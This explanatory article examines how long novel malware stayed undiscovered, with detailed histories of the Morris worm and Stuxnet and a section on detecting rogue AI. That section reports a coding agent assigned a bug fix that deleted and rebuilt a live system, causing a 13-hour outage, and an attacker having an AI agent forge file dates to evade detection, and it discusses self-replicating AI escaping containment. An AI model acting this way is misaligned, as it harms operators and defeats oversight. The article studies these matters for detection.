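# How long novel and stealthy malware went undiscovered, from the Morris worm to SolarWinds

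## What counts as discovering malware, and how is the delay measured?

Malware is software written to damage computers, steal from them or use them without their owners' consent. Security products stop most of it early because it resembles older malware. A few programs were new or quiet enough to run for a long time before anyone knew what they were. In 1988, system administrators took about a day to work out what the Morris worm was. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had been running for a year or more when analysts recognized it in 2010. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, spies hid their code in the updates of a widely used network-management product and stayed unnoticed for months. Another sabotage program, fast16, became public only in 2026.

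The "date of discovery" of a piece of malware can refer to several different events. For example, an engineer might complain about a crashing machine in spring, an antivirus analyst might find the cause in summer, and a newspaper might explain the program's purpose in autumn. A history of that program could correctly give any of the three as the discovery date.

### Six moments in one case

First activity is when the program first acts on a machine that does not belong to its makers. The first recorded trace is the earliest evidence of the program in a log, file system or archive, whether or not anyone reads it. At some point a person notices an anomaly, an unexplained departure from normal behaviour such as a slow server or a login at four in the morning. Recognition comes when someone correctly concludes that an intruder, or a hostile or uncontrolled program, caused it. Understanding usually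 takes longer because it means knowing how the program works, what it is for and how far it has spread. Public disclosure lets everyone else look for the program.

In an invented case, a program starts running on a firm's server on 1 March, and the first entry about it appears in the firm's central log on 3 March. On 10 March an administrator notices a fault and restarts the server, which seems to fix the problem. Analysts identify the program on 1 June, work out its purpose by 1 September and publish their findings on 15 September.

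| Moment | Date | Days since first activity |
|---|---|---|
| First activity | 1 March | 0 |
| First recorded trace | 3 March | 2 |
| First anomaly noticed by a person | 10 March | 9 |
| Recognition | 1 June | 92 |
| Understanding | 1 September | 184 |
| Public disclosure | 15 September | 198 |

The delay is therefore 9, 92, 184 or 198 days, depending on the end point. Someone could truthfully cite the first number to praise the firm's staff or the last to alarm the public. The term "discovery lag", when used without further comment, means the time from first activity to recognition, which is 92 days here.

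Recognition is the natural end point for the delay because nobody can act against the program itself until someone recognizes it. The administrator who restarted the machine on 10 March was treating a fault, and the restart may have made the later analysts' work harder, since it wiped whatever the program kept only in memory. Even after recognition, between June and September, the firm could delete the program wherever it turned up but could not yet say what it had taken or where else to search.

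The six moments do not always come in this order, and some cases lack one or two of them. An automatic scanner can flag a file before anyone notices an anomaly, and a company can announce a break-in before it understands it.

Formats for exchanging data about break-ins also record several dates rather than one. The STIX Project's format has nine time fields for each incident, including the first malicious action, the initial compromise, the first theft of data, discovery, containment and reporting. It defines discovery as the time when the organization learned that the incident had occurred, which corresponds to recognition. None of the nine fields records an anomaly that somebody saw and dismissed, so the restart on 10 March would go unrecorded, although it was the firm's best chance to catch the program early.

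How much that chance mattered depends on what the program does with the time, because it spreads or steals unopposed until someone recognizes it. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten days, it is about two when the administrator restarts the server and nearly 600 on 1 June. Other kinds of harm take far less time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the break-ins that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median time between an intruder's first entry and the hand-over of that access to a second criminal group was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. When an attack moves that fast, even prompt recognition mostly limits the damage rather than preventing it.

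### One victim or the whole campaign

Suppose the invented program also entered a second and a third firm on 1 May. The analysts who identified it on 1 June worked for the second firm, so that firm's delay was 31 days, although the program had gone undiscovered for 92. The third firm checked its servers only after the announcement of 15 September. Its delay was 137 days, longer than the delay for the program as a whole.

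Victim delay runs from the entry into one network to recognition there. Campaign delay runs from the first activity anywhere to the first recognition anywhere, so it is the measure of how long a new kind of program can stay unknown to the world. "Campaign" is an established term in the security industry. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a later version of the same data format, uses it for a set of attacks over a period of time against a specific set of targets.

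Most published figures measure victim delay, usually called dwell time. Reed (2023), writing for IBM, describes Mandiant's version as the median number of days an attacker is in a target's environment before detection. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts until the intruder is detected and removed, so its dwell time for the same intrusion can be longer than Mandiant's. In VCDB, a public collection of incidents that Verizon runs, the corresponding field records the time from compromise until discovery "by the victim organization", in units from seconds to years, or as "Never" or "Unknown". If a victim never discovers an intrusion, there is no duration to include in an average. Mandiant's global median for 2025, 14 days, describes individual victims whose intruders somebody eventually found.

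The gap between the two delays depends a good deal on how a program spreads. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without a user's help, so it can reach thousands of victims in hours, and any one of them may discover it and alert the rest. A supply-chain compromise reaches its victims through software or updates they trust, and its start date is open to argument. The attackers enter the supplier's network, later slip their code into an update, and later still a customer installs it. The code typically includes a backdoor, which is hidden code that gives an outsider access to a system, and the attackers may not use it until some time after the installation. A customer will date its own compromise from the installation, while an account of the whole campaign may begin with the breach of the supplier, months earlier.

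Some intruders get in through a zero-day, a software flaw that they exploit before its maker knows about it or has a fix. Zero-days are no longer unusual. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix was available. A firm can therefore have an intruder even if it has installed every update.

### Working out when it began

The person who recognizes malware can usually say what day it happened, but almost no one witnesses its first activity, so investigators reconstruct that date afterwards and often revise it. In OASIS Open's format, a campaign has a "first seen" date, which analysts may move back when someone reports an older sighting. Each such revision lengthens the measured delay, sometimes long after the press reported a shorter one.

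The best evidence is telemetry, the logs and measurements that systems record about their own activity, but it expires, and some machines produce hardly any. Kutscher reports that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organizations keep their logs for 90. At those organizations, no logs remain for about the first 300 days of such an intrusion, including the day the intruder got in. BRICKSTORM also resides in the memory of network appliances, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools, so the device itself may offer no better record.

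The invented firm can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it keeps logs for 90 days and its analysts open them on 15 June, the oldest surviving entry is from 17 March, a week after the administrator saw the fault. Intruders who delete logs cause the same error deliberately. Missing logs always make the intrusion seem to start later and the delay seem shorter, which is a reason to treat many published delays as minimums.

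When a programmer compiles source code, turning it into a file that a computer can run, the compiler normally stamps the file with the time. Analysts who have a sample, a copy of a suspicious file kept for study, can read that timestamp. If it is accurate, that copy cannot have been in use any earlier. The timestamp does not show when anyone first used the file, and an older version may exist that no analyst has seen.

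Malware makers also sometimes forge the stamp. MITRE's *Indicator Removal* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques that its editors have kept up to date, lists dozens of cases of forged times. Early versions of a backdoor called Gazer carried a fake compile time, and the makers of the spying program InvisiMole set its compile time to zero. But a wrong date does not prove forgery. Many samples of a program called Misdat have garbled compile times because their makers used Borland Delphi, a development tool that mangles the stamp by default.

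Attackers more often forge the times that the operating system records for each file, such as when it was created and last changed. They commonly copy the dates of a legitimate file nearby, as Stuxnet did with its driver files and the SolarWinds intruders did with their backdoors. An investigator who sorts a folder by date to find new files will then miss the malicious one, and an investigator who believes the forged date will place the start of the intrusion years too early. Windows keeps two sets of times for each file, which allows a partial check. Ordinary programs can change the set that users see, but changing the other usually requires deeper access to the system or a trick such as moving the file. A mismatch between the two sets is a warning sign, so some attackers alter both.

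Upload records are harder to tamper with. Researchers and companies submit suspicious files to shared scanning services, which record the date by their own clocks. That date proves that the file existed by then, but not that anyone examined it closely. The upload need not even come from a victim, since a program's author may submit a copy to see whether the scanners detect it. Investigators therefore prefer a start date that two or more independent kinds of evidence support, but for many programs they have only one.

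### When the program is an AI system

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and operator, for instance by breaking into systems or running copies of itself without authorization. If a person directs an AI system to break in, that is misuse. One example in MITRE's catalogue is a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, preserve the original dates on files to avoid detection. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, makes the same distinction.

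Other definitions are narrower. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Bollinger and colleagues, describes loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) discusses "rogue AI" as a highly capable system that works to preserve itself. Those definitions suit a discussion of catastrophe, but they are awkward for a study of detection because they would exclude a system that its operators caught within an hour and switched off. The remaining cases would be mostly those in which detection had failed. The wider definition includes the early catches. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates systems that intentionally undermine human control from accidental cases, such as groups of agents whose automated competition for resources moves too fast for anyone to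 step in. The wider definition covers both, since the delay can be measured for either.

All six moments carry over to a rogue AI, but first activity is harder to date. Stuxnet was hostile from the first instruction it ran, whereas an AI agent may do authorized work for weeks and then exceed its authority without any new program arriving on the machine. Bollinger and colleagues recount how, in December 2025, a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The delay there starts when the agent decided to delete the system, not when it was installed. That case had a clear beginning, but the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, expects loss of control to come on gradually (*An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, 2026), in which case the first day may be a matter of judgement.

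Late recognition is more serious when an AI system can copy itself, as a worm does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself independently, and notes that an agent which spreads beyond its developer's machines becomes harder to control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds that containment may not work at all if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A long delay in recognizing such a system could therefore leave people unable to stop it, whereas with ordinary malware it means more machines to clean.

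## Why did the Morris worm take a day to understand?

On the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The worm slowed machines down until nobody could use them, which made it very conspicuous, though it deleted none of its victims' files and sent no stolen data anywhere. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, found it a little over five hours after its release. But a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) needed 25 hours from the release to identify one of its main ways of breaking in, and almost ten more to get a copy running under observation.

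People noticed the worm much sooner than they understood it. It had several ways into a machine, and those who found one tended to think they had worked out how it spread. Many sites also reacted by switching off their mail, which experts were using to share what they knew.

### How it broke in

The worm could run only on VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations that used a version of the UNIX operating system derived from Berkeley's. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) and *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) describe its methods based on decompiled copies, in which programmers had turned the machine code back into readable source code.

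One way in was sendmail, the program that delivered mail on most of these machines. It had a debugging mode for testing. Any remote sender could enter this mode with the command "debug" and then address a message to a list of commands instead of a person, and sendmail would run them. Several people had told Berkeley that the mode was enabled by default, but it was still enabled in the next release and in the version that Sun shipped.

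The finger service answered enquiries about a machine's users, such as their full names and office telephone numbers. It set aside 512 bytes of memory for each enquiry but did not check whether the enquiry was longer than that. The worm sent 536 bytes, most of them machine instructions. The extra 24 bytes overwrote the address where the processor would continue after the service finished, so the processor ran the worm's instructions and opened a command line for it. The attack worked only on VAX machines. In May 1988 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had apparently used a similar flaw in a different finger program. An administrator there noticed that Berkeley's version had the flaw too and wrote to Berkeley, but according to Seeley nobody appreciated how serious it was.

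The worm also guessed passwords. UNIX kept them in scrambled form in a file that every user could read. The worm scrambled its guesses in the same way and looked for matches, so no failed login appeared in any log. It tried the account name, the same name doubled or reversed, and the owner's first and last names, then a list of 432 words that it carried, and finally the machine's own dictionary. A match often gave it access to other machines, because people reused passwords. Many users and administrators had also listed other computers from which people could log in without a password. The worm used these lists to choose its targets and, where a target also listed the infected machine, to log in directly.

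However it got in, the worm sent over the source code of a 99-line program and compiled it on the victim's machine. That program connected back to the attacking computer and fetched the rest of the worm, in versions for VAX and Sun computers. Once running, the new copy deleted its files from the disk and renamed itself "sh", the name of the ordinary UNIX command interpreter.

### From the launch to a working copy

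*With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), by Eichin and Rochlis of the MIT team, gives the fullest chronology. The table combines it with Seeley's times for Berkeley and for the Friday afternoon announcement, converted from Pacific to Eastern time.

| Eastern time | Hours since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5:02 p.m. | 0 | Launch; the worm infects a second Cornell machine two minutes later |
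| About 9 p.m. | 4 | The worm reaches Stanford |
| 10:04 p.m. | 5.0 | The worm reaches Berkeley, where staff soon find it |
| After 10 p.m. | 5 or more | A group at the MIT Media Lab kills "a local runaway program" |
| 11:40 p.m. | 6.6 | Berkeley staff work out the sendmail and trusted-host attacks |
| Thursday, 2:28 a.m. | 9.4 | Peter Yee sends the first public warning |
| 3:10 a.m. | 10.1 | The Media Lab posts a notice |
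| 5:58 a.m. | 12.9 | Keith Bostic of Berkeley publishes the first fix |
| 11:30 a.m. | 18.5 | The military network cuts its mail links to the research network |
| About 6 p.m. | 25 | The MIT team understands the finger attack |
| 10:18 p.m. | 29.3 | Bostic publishes a fix for the finger service |
| Friday, 3:40 a.m. | 34.6 | The worm runs in an isolated test at MIT |
| 3:36 p.m. | 46.6 | MIT announces that it and Berkeley have fully disassembled the worm |

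At the Media Lab, Pascal Chesnais mistook the worm's processes for an ordinary runaway program. His group killed them, and everything seemed normal. They went out for dinner, and afterwards worked out that the program was coming in from outside by mail. The lab's connection to the campus network went down at 11:40 p.m. If the group cut it in response, they took at most 100 minutes from noticing the processes to recognizing that the program came from outside. But Chesnais did not post a notice until 3:10 a.m., and he posted it on the lab's own computer, so it reached mainly people who logged in there.

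By then, Yee (1988), in *Internet VIRUS alert*, had warned a large mailing list that an attack was under way at Berkeley, Stanford, NASA's Ames laboratory and two other sites. (Many people called the program a virus at the time.) He described the route through the mail system and advised administrators to turn off the services it used. He wrote that deleting the worm's files was not enough because they would return with the next wave. Eichin and Rochlis date the message to 2:28 a.m. on Wednesday, which would be more than 14 hours before the launch, but the original carries Thursday's date. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) gives 11:28 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, which is three hours too early, probably because someone mistook a Pacific time for an Eastern one.

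Bostic's 5:58 a.m. fix disabled sendmail's debug command. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler and the linker, the tools the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. Renaming them stopped the worm whatever route it used, so within 13 hours of the launch a careful administrator could protect a machine without understanding the whole attack. The sendmail fix alone left the other routes open. When the Lawrence Livermore laboratory installed a sendmail fix on one VAX and reconnected it as a test, the worm came back.

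At about 6 p.m. on Thursday, Ron Hoffmann of MIT's network group saw the worm trying to log into a router. The attempt came from a machine that everyone had thought immune because its sendmail had no debug command. On that machine the worm was running under the user name "nobody", and finger was the only network service that used that name. The team called Berkeley, which confirmed that the worm was getting in through finger.

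Investigators still did not see how the worm was breaking in through the finger service. The service was a very short program, and the copy on the infected machine was identical to a known good one. Bill Sommerfeld, who worked for Apollo Computer and MIT, guessed that an overlong request was overwriting memory. He tested the idea by writing a harmless attack that sent back the word "Bozo!"

The MIT team did not begin serious decompiling until after midnight. Programmers had already decoded most of the worm's text, which its author had disguised with a simple cipher. By 1 a.m. on Friday the team had two workstations and a monitoring computer ready behind a bridge that separated them from the rest of the network, but they could not infect the target machine. The worm quits silently if it starts without a copy of its 99-line source program. Seeley suspects this was meant to slow down people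 who experimented with it. The team had to decompile enough of the code to learn what the worm needed before John Kohl got it running at 3:40 a.m. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, which put a specially protected machine on the network as bait, did not catch a copy until Saturday.

Meanwhile, administrators could not tell that the worm was harmless to their data. Spafford recalls a common fear that it was quietly altering system files while everyone worked to remove it. On Thursday, two programmers at MIT modified a file-search tool to report low-level modification times, and by 1 p.m. they had verified that the worm had changed no files on one infected machine. Ruling out a delayed attack on every machine required the decompiled code.

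### Why it overloaded machines

The worm infected the central machine of the University of Utah's computer science department at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time. The machine's load, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was usually between 0.5 and 2 in the evening. It rose to 5 after 32 minutes and 16 after 72. After 77 minutes the machine had reached its limit of 100 runnable processes, and nobody could use it. An administrator killed the worms at 1:20 a.m., but 21 minutes later the load was 27.

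Morris had tried to prevent this. When a new copy started, it looked for another copy on the same machine. If it found one, the two drew random numbers, and the loser marked itself to quit. Had that worked, most machines would have carried about one copy each. Spafford and Seeley identify several reasons why it did not:

- One copy in seven skipped the check and became, in Spafford's word, "immortal". He thinks Morris did this to defeat administrators who might run a fake worm that told real ones to quit.
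- A copy that lost the draw did not stop at once. It went on guessing passwords and attacking other machines for some time before it exited.
- A new copy did not inherit its parent's list of infected machines, so it would attack the parent's machine again.

The immortal copies alone would eventually have filled a machine. If the worm entered a computer 70 times, about ten copies would stay for good even if the rest of the rule worked perfectly.

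Eichin and Rochlis add that the check often failed when several copies started within 5 to 20 seconds of each other, or when the machine was too slow to finish the exchange in time. Each copy that survived slowed the machine further, which made the next check more likely to fail. An early draft by Eichin, written for the meeting of 8 November, claimed that the worm performed the check only one time in fifteen, but the later analyses agree that it usually performed the check and that the check often failed.

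### Would a corrected worm have stayed hidden?

Eichin and Rochlis write that people noticed the worm because it spread much faster than its author expected. A worm with a working reinfection rule might have remained unknown for a long time. One MIT student's experience supports this. At about 4 a.m. on Thursday, Richard Basch saw a "text table full" message from a development machine, meaning that a system table of running programs was full. He was busy with a course project and ignored it. When he came back at about 8 a.m., he found many copies of the message and investigated. A single worm on that machine might not have triggered the message.

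The worm also hid by replacing its process with a new one about every three minutes, so no single process seemed to use much computing time. Even a diligent administrator would probably not have noticed a few short-lived shells. According to the National Computer Security Center, the spread looked like routine activity to the people monitoring the military and research networks. A corrected worm, with fewer copies on each machine, would also have spread more slowly, because a machine with many copies attacked others more often.

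The worm also left signs other than overload. At SRI International, a research institute in California, the computer science laboratory was largely unaffected, but its staff still noticed unusual commands and an excess of audit records. At 4:51 a.m. on Thursday, Chris Hanson of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that for hours there had been attempts to connect to several gateways, one every second or two. When the worm tested whether a machine was reachable, it left an error message in the log on most systems. Fixing the reinfection rule would have reduced these traces but not eliminated them, since even a single copy had to look for new machines to infect. Rapid spread attracts attention even if no individual machine suffers much, as it did in 2003 with Slammer, a much faster worm.

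A corrected worm would therefore probably have stayed hidden for some hours longer, or perhaps a few days. Seeley proposed simulating the population rule, which would show how many copies a typical machine would have carried, but not how long its administrator would have overlooked them. To stay hidden for weeks, the worm would also have had to make far fewer attacks. Morris's tests went on for eleven days without anyone raising an alarm, which suggests that making fewer attacks might have worked.

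### Signals that nobody used

After the outbreak, Gene Myers of the National Computer Security Center found those tests in Cornell's mail logs. They were trials of the sendmail attack, run from 19 to 28 October, with more on 29 October. Measured from the first trial, the discovery lag is 14 days rather than five hours. The launch is the better starting point, though, because the trials involved only one part of the worm and the complete program did not start to spread until 2 November.

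The Media Lab's logs may contain traces of further tests, but the evidence is weaker. A telnet error message that often appeared just before the worm attacked also appeared nine times between 26 October and the afternoon of 2 November, well before the flood of these messages began at 9:48 that night. Eichin and Rochlis assume that the nine were ordinary dropped connections, which nobody can check because the log did not record where the connections came from.

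Other information went to people who could have used it, but they did not notice it in time. Edward Wang of Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about 8 a.m. on Thursday, ten hours before the MIT team did, and sent mail about it to his colleague Mike Karels. Seeley writes that Karels did not notice the message for 12 hours, while Eichin and Rochlis say that it went unread until the crisis was over. Two other people reported the finger mechanism to Bostic and to Gene Spafford at Purdue University that evening, but in the rush nobody registered what they had found.

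Missing logs still make it hard to tell where and when the outbreak began. Several early victims traced their infection to a computer called prep at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Prep forwarded its system log to another machine, which was down, and its record of logins had been cut short by the time anyone looked. Two investigators believed that the worm had started on prep, through a remote login from Cornell, but the Cornell logs show it spreading there at 5:04 p.m. Spafford puts the first run at around 6 p.m., and *The Morris Worm*, a retrospective from thirty years later, says it was released from MIT at around 8:30 p.m. If the worm started at 8:30 p.m., every delay in the table would be about three and a half hours shorter.

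The MIT team also spent part of Thursday night on a false lead. At about 9 p.m. they found the network address of a Berkeley computer, ernie, inside the worm, and it looked as if the program was reporting to someone there. They thought they saw messages going to ernie and replies coming back. Tim Shepard spent an hour or two searching hundreds of megabytes of traffic records from a part of the network with infected machines, and found no unusual traffic to ernie. The decompiled code showed that about one copy in fifteen was supposed to send ernie a single byte, but a programming error prevented it from sending anything. Spafford thinks the address may have been there only to throw suspicion on Berkeley.

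### A warning that arrived on Saturday

At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard sent an anonymous message on behalf of the worm's author to the mailing list Yee had used. He passed on the author's apology and advised administrators to disable or repair the finger service, remove the debug command from sendmail and switch off the service through which the worm used guessed passwords. According to Eichin and Rochlis, only the worm's originator could have known the detail about finger at that hour. Sudduth later admitted writing the message and said he had not wanted to answer questions about how he knew.

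The MIT team could have had this information more than 14 hours before they worked out the finger attack themselves. But Sudduth's message had to pass through relay.cs.net, a large mail-forwarding computer that was out of service for most of the crisis. Seeley says its operators had shut it down to fight the worm.

According to the chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, Sudduth's warning was delayed 20 hours at the relay and took another 6 to reach MIT. The message headers printed with the chronology imply a much longer delay. The relay received the message at 3:47 a.m. on Thursday and delivered it to the mailing list's computer in California 46.6 hours later, at 11:23 p.m. Pacific time on Friday (2:23 a.m. on Saturday in Boston). It reached MIT 3.6 hours after that, at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, 50.4 hours after Sudduth sent it. The shorter figures are probably a misreading of the headers,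 because overlooking the changes of day and time zone gives just under 20 hours for the relay and a little over 6 for the last step. Seeley's "almost two days" agrees with the longer figures. The MIT team first read the warning on Saturday afternoon, when they had already taken the worm apart.

Many sites first reacted by shutting off mail, which Eichin and Rochlis consider a serious mistake. This kept fixes from arriving by mail, even though the worm could still enter through finger or a guessed password. MIT and Berkeley never disconnected from the outside and were able to work together throughout.

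### The guess of 6,000 machines and the founding of CERT

Most accounts of the worm say that it infected 6,000 computers. The figure comes from a Boston television crew's interview with two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, on Thursday evening. They said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole Internet. Some explained the arithmetic, but others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. *The Morris Worm* repeats the number as an estimate for the first 24 hours. The astronomer Cliff Stoll, who fought the worm at Harvard, put the total at about 1,000 by 4 a.m. on Thursday, and Seeley says only "hundreds or thousands".

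Nobody had the job of counting, or of collecting reports. Experts found each other through personal contacts, and someone who needed to reach the manager of another university's network at three in the morning often had no number to call. On 8 November the National Computer Security Center brought researchers and officials together in Baltimore. They recommended a coordination centre reachable at any hour, a response team of specialists, and telephone lines with recorded bulletins in case the network failed. They also recommended training, because many operators had not known enough to recognise that a worm had attacked their systems. Eichin and Rochlis, who both attended, agreed with most of this in principle but doubted it would work.

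The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) describes a further review by senior officials, who met on 14 November. Before the year ended, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Administrators could now report a break-in to one place at any hour and learn whether the same thing had happened at other sites.

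## Why was Stuxnet not recognized until 2010?

The makers of Stuxnet wanted it to wear out the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, slowly enough that the plant's engineers would blame their own equipment. The Morris worm, by contrast, overloaded machines, which exposed it within hours of its release. Stuxnet spread among Iranian companies for almost a year before anyone recognized it, and an older version had existed for at least a year and a half before the spread began.

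An enrichment centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate its isotopes. At Natanz, pipes joined the centrifuges into groups of 164, called cascades. Small industrial computers called controllers, made by Siemens, worked the valves and set how fast the centrifuges spun. Nobody could reach the controllers from the Internet. Engineers programmed them from ordinary Windows computers with Siemens software called Step 7, and often moved files between those computers on USB drives. Stuxnet also travelled on USB drives, from one Windows computer to the next, until it reached one that programmed the controllers it targeted.

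### The versions and their delays

The oldest recovered version of Stuxnet is 0.5. On 3 November 2005, its makers registered the servers that would send it updates. Someone submitted a copy to a public scanning service on 15 November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Version 0.5 attacked the plant's valves, and its makers had set it to stop infecting computers on 4 July 2009. Version 1.001, compiled 12 days before that date, on 22 June, attacked the speed of the rotors instead, as did versions 1.100 of March 2010 and 1.101 of April 2010.

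VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported one of the 1.x versions on 17 June 2010, and the news spread widely in July. The American antivirus company Symantec did not identify version 0.5 until February 2013, when McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues published the dates given above in *Stuxnet 0.5*.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the servers for version 0.5, 3 November 2005 | VirusBlokAda's report, 17 June 2010 | 1,687 days |
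| Upload of version 0.5, 15 November 2007 | VirusBlokAda's report | 945 days |
| First recorded infection by version 1.001, 23 June 2009 | VirusBlokAda's report | 359 days |
| First recorded infection by version 1.100, 23 March 2010 | VirusBlokAda's report | 86 days |
| VirusBlokAda's report | Publication that the target was Iran's nuclear program, 16 September 2010 | 91 days |
| Upload of version 0.5 | Identification of version 0.5, February 2013 | About 5 years and 3 months |

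The figure of 359 days is the most reliable because it comes from a log kept by the program itself. The discovery lag for Stuxnet as a whole is longer but less certain. The figure of 1,687 days counts from the registration of a server, which is only preparation, so it is too long unless the program was already running in 2005. The copy uploaded in 2007 may not have come from a victim, although McDonald and colleagues take it as a sign that the program was already in use. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, puts the first release about a year before June 2009, which would make the lag roughly two years. Most of the compile times inside version 0.5 fall around 2001 and look unreliable, so they do not establish when it was first used. Other versions existed that nobody has recovered.

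### How it stayed hidden on Windows

Stuxnet had nothing to sabotage on most of the computers it reached, so a cement works, for example, could carry it indefinitely without damage to its machinery. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the 1.x versions checked for one model of controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) made by either of two companies, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The motors also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Version 0.5 was even more selective. It read the labels that engineers had given to valves and sensors, and went ahead only if they matched the naming scheme and layout of Natanz.

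Version 0.5 also spread slowly, because it copied itself only into Step 7 project files and reached a new computer when somebody opened an infected project there. It exploited no flaw in Windows. Ralph Langner writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that its installer looked like a legitimate Siemens project, or at worst a pirated one. The only oddity was the missing copyright notice and licence terms.

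The later versions had more ways to spread. Version 1.001 could start from a USB drive through Windows Autorun and cross a local network through a flaw in the print spooler, the service that queues documents for printing. From March 2010, Stuxnet also used a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, so opening a folder on an infected USB drive was enough to run the program. Its makers still limited the spread. Stuxnet never tried random Internet addresses, and it deleted its files from a USB drive once the drive had infected three computers.

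Stuxnet installed drivers, which are programs that work at a low level of the operating system, so that it would run every time a computer started. Windows trusts a driver more readily if it carries a digital signature from a known company. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet had no signed drivers. In January 2010 its makers began signing them with a certificate stolen from the chip maker Realtek, and they later used one stolen from JMicron. The stolen certificates therefore cannot explain why nobody recognized Stuxnet in 2009.

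One of the drivers was a rootkit, software that hides other software by changing what the operating system reports. When a user opened a folder, the driver removed Stuxnet's files from the list. It filtered out shortcut files of exactly 4,171 bytes and certain temporary files whose names contained four digits adding up to a multiple of ten. Stuxnet also chose which trusted process to run inside based on the computer's antivirus product. With some products, that process was part of the antivirus program itself.

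Stuxnet's network traffic also looked ordinary. The four servers for version 0.5 all displayed the home page of a fake advertising agency. Later versions contacted two addresses that sounded like football sites over HTTP, which company firewalls generally let through.

### How it hid the sabotage

Step 7 communicates with a controller through a single library file. Stuxnet replaced this file with its own version, which passed calls to 93 of the 109 functions on to the original and intercepted the other 16, including those that read, write and list the code on a controller. If an engineer asked to see a block of code that Stuxnet had altered, the false library returned a clean copy. It left Stuxnet's own blocks out of any listing. If the engineer wrote new code to an infected block, the library infected that code before it reached the controller. An engineer who suspected a problem and inspected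 the controller in the normal way would have found nothing wrong.

Before attacking, version 0.5 waited until the cascades had been running steadily, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop while it closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade. Gas continued to flow in but could not get out, so the pressure rose. The operators' screens and the plant's own control program both received the recorded readings, which showed normal operation and gave no cause for an alarm.

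The 1.x versions monitored the motors for about 13 days, then drove them at 1,410 hertz (84,600 revolutions a minute, compared with a normal 63,000) for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, they slowed the rotors almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes. They kept alternating between the two attacks at intervals of roughly 27 days. The sabotage took up about 65 minutes in every 53 days, less than a thousandth of the time, so an engineer who checked a machine at a random moment would almost certainly have seen it running normally.

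Symantec and Langner disagree about how the rotor attack deceived the operators. According to Symantec, Stuxnet recorded the normal frequencies and played them back to WinCC, the Siemens program for monitoring a plant. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and says that only the valve attack replayed recorded readings. In his account, the rotor attack suspended the controller's normal program, which was supposed to keep updating the speed stored in the controller's memory, so the stored speed stayed at its value from before the attack. Either way, a monitoring screen would have shown a constant, normal speed. Langner is not sure that Natanz used WinCC for the rotors.

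Langner considers the rotor attack crude compared with the earlier attack. Staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Infected monitoring computers also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that should not have been there. His team noticed this traffic within hours in their laboratory, but someone at Natanz would have needed a reason to look for it.

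The plant's engineers had little reason to suspect sabotage, because its centrifuges were an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably, and they broke routinely. Valves could isolate each centrifuge from its cascade, so engineers could replace it while the others kept running. A disconnected centrifuge appeared as a grey dot on the control screens, and two such dots are visible in an official press photograph from 2008. Iran also kept at least one spare centrifuge for every two installed. Langner infers from the code that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to shorten their lives instead, because engineers would easily have traced a sudden catastrophe to its cause.

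### What people noticed before June 2010

Two of the flaws that Stuxnet used had already been exploited or published elsewhere. A variant of Zlob, an unrelated trojan (malware that poses as a harmless program), was using the shortcut flaw by 20 November 2008, some 16 months before Stuxnet did. Nobody identified the flaw at the time, and Microsoft did not fix it until 2 August 2010. In April 2009 the security magazine *Hakin9* published details of the print-spooler flaw. Stuxnet was using it two months later, but Microsoft fixed it only in September 2010, after Symantec had rediscovered it in Stuxnet.

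If Microsoft had acted on either clue, it would have fixed a vulnerability that Stuxnet used, but it would not have learned that Stuxnet existed. An early fix might even have delayed the discovery by slowing the worm's spread.

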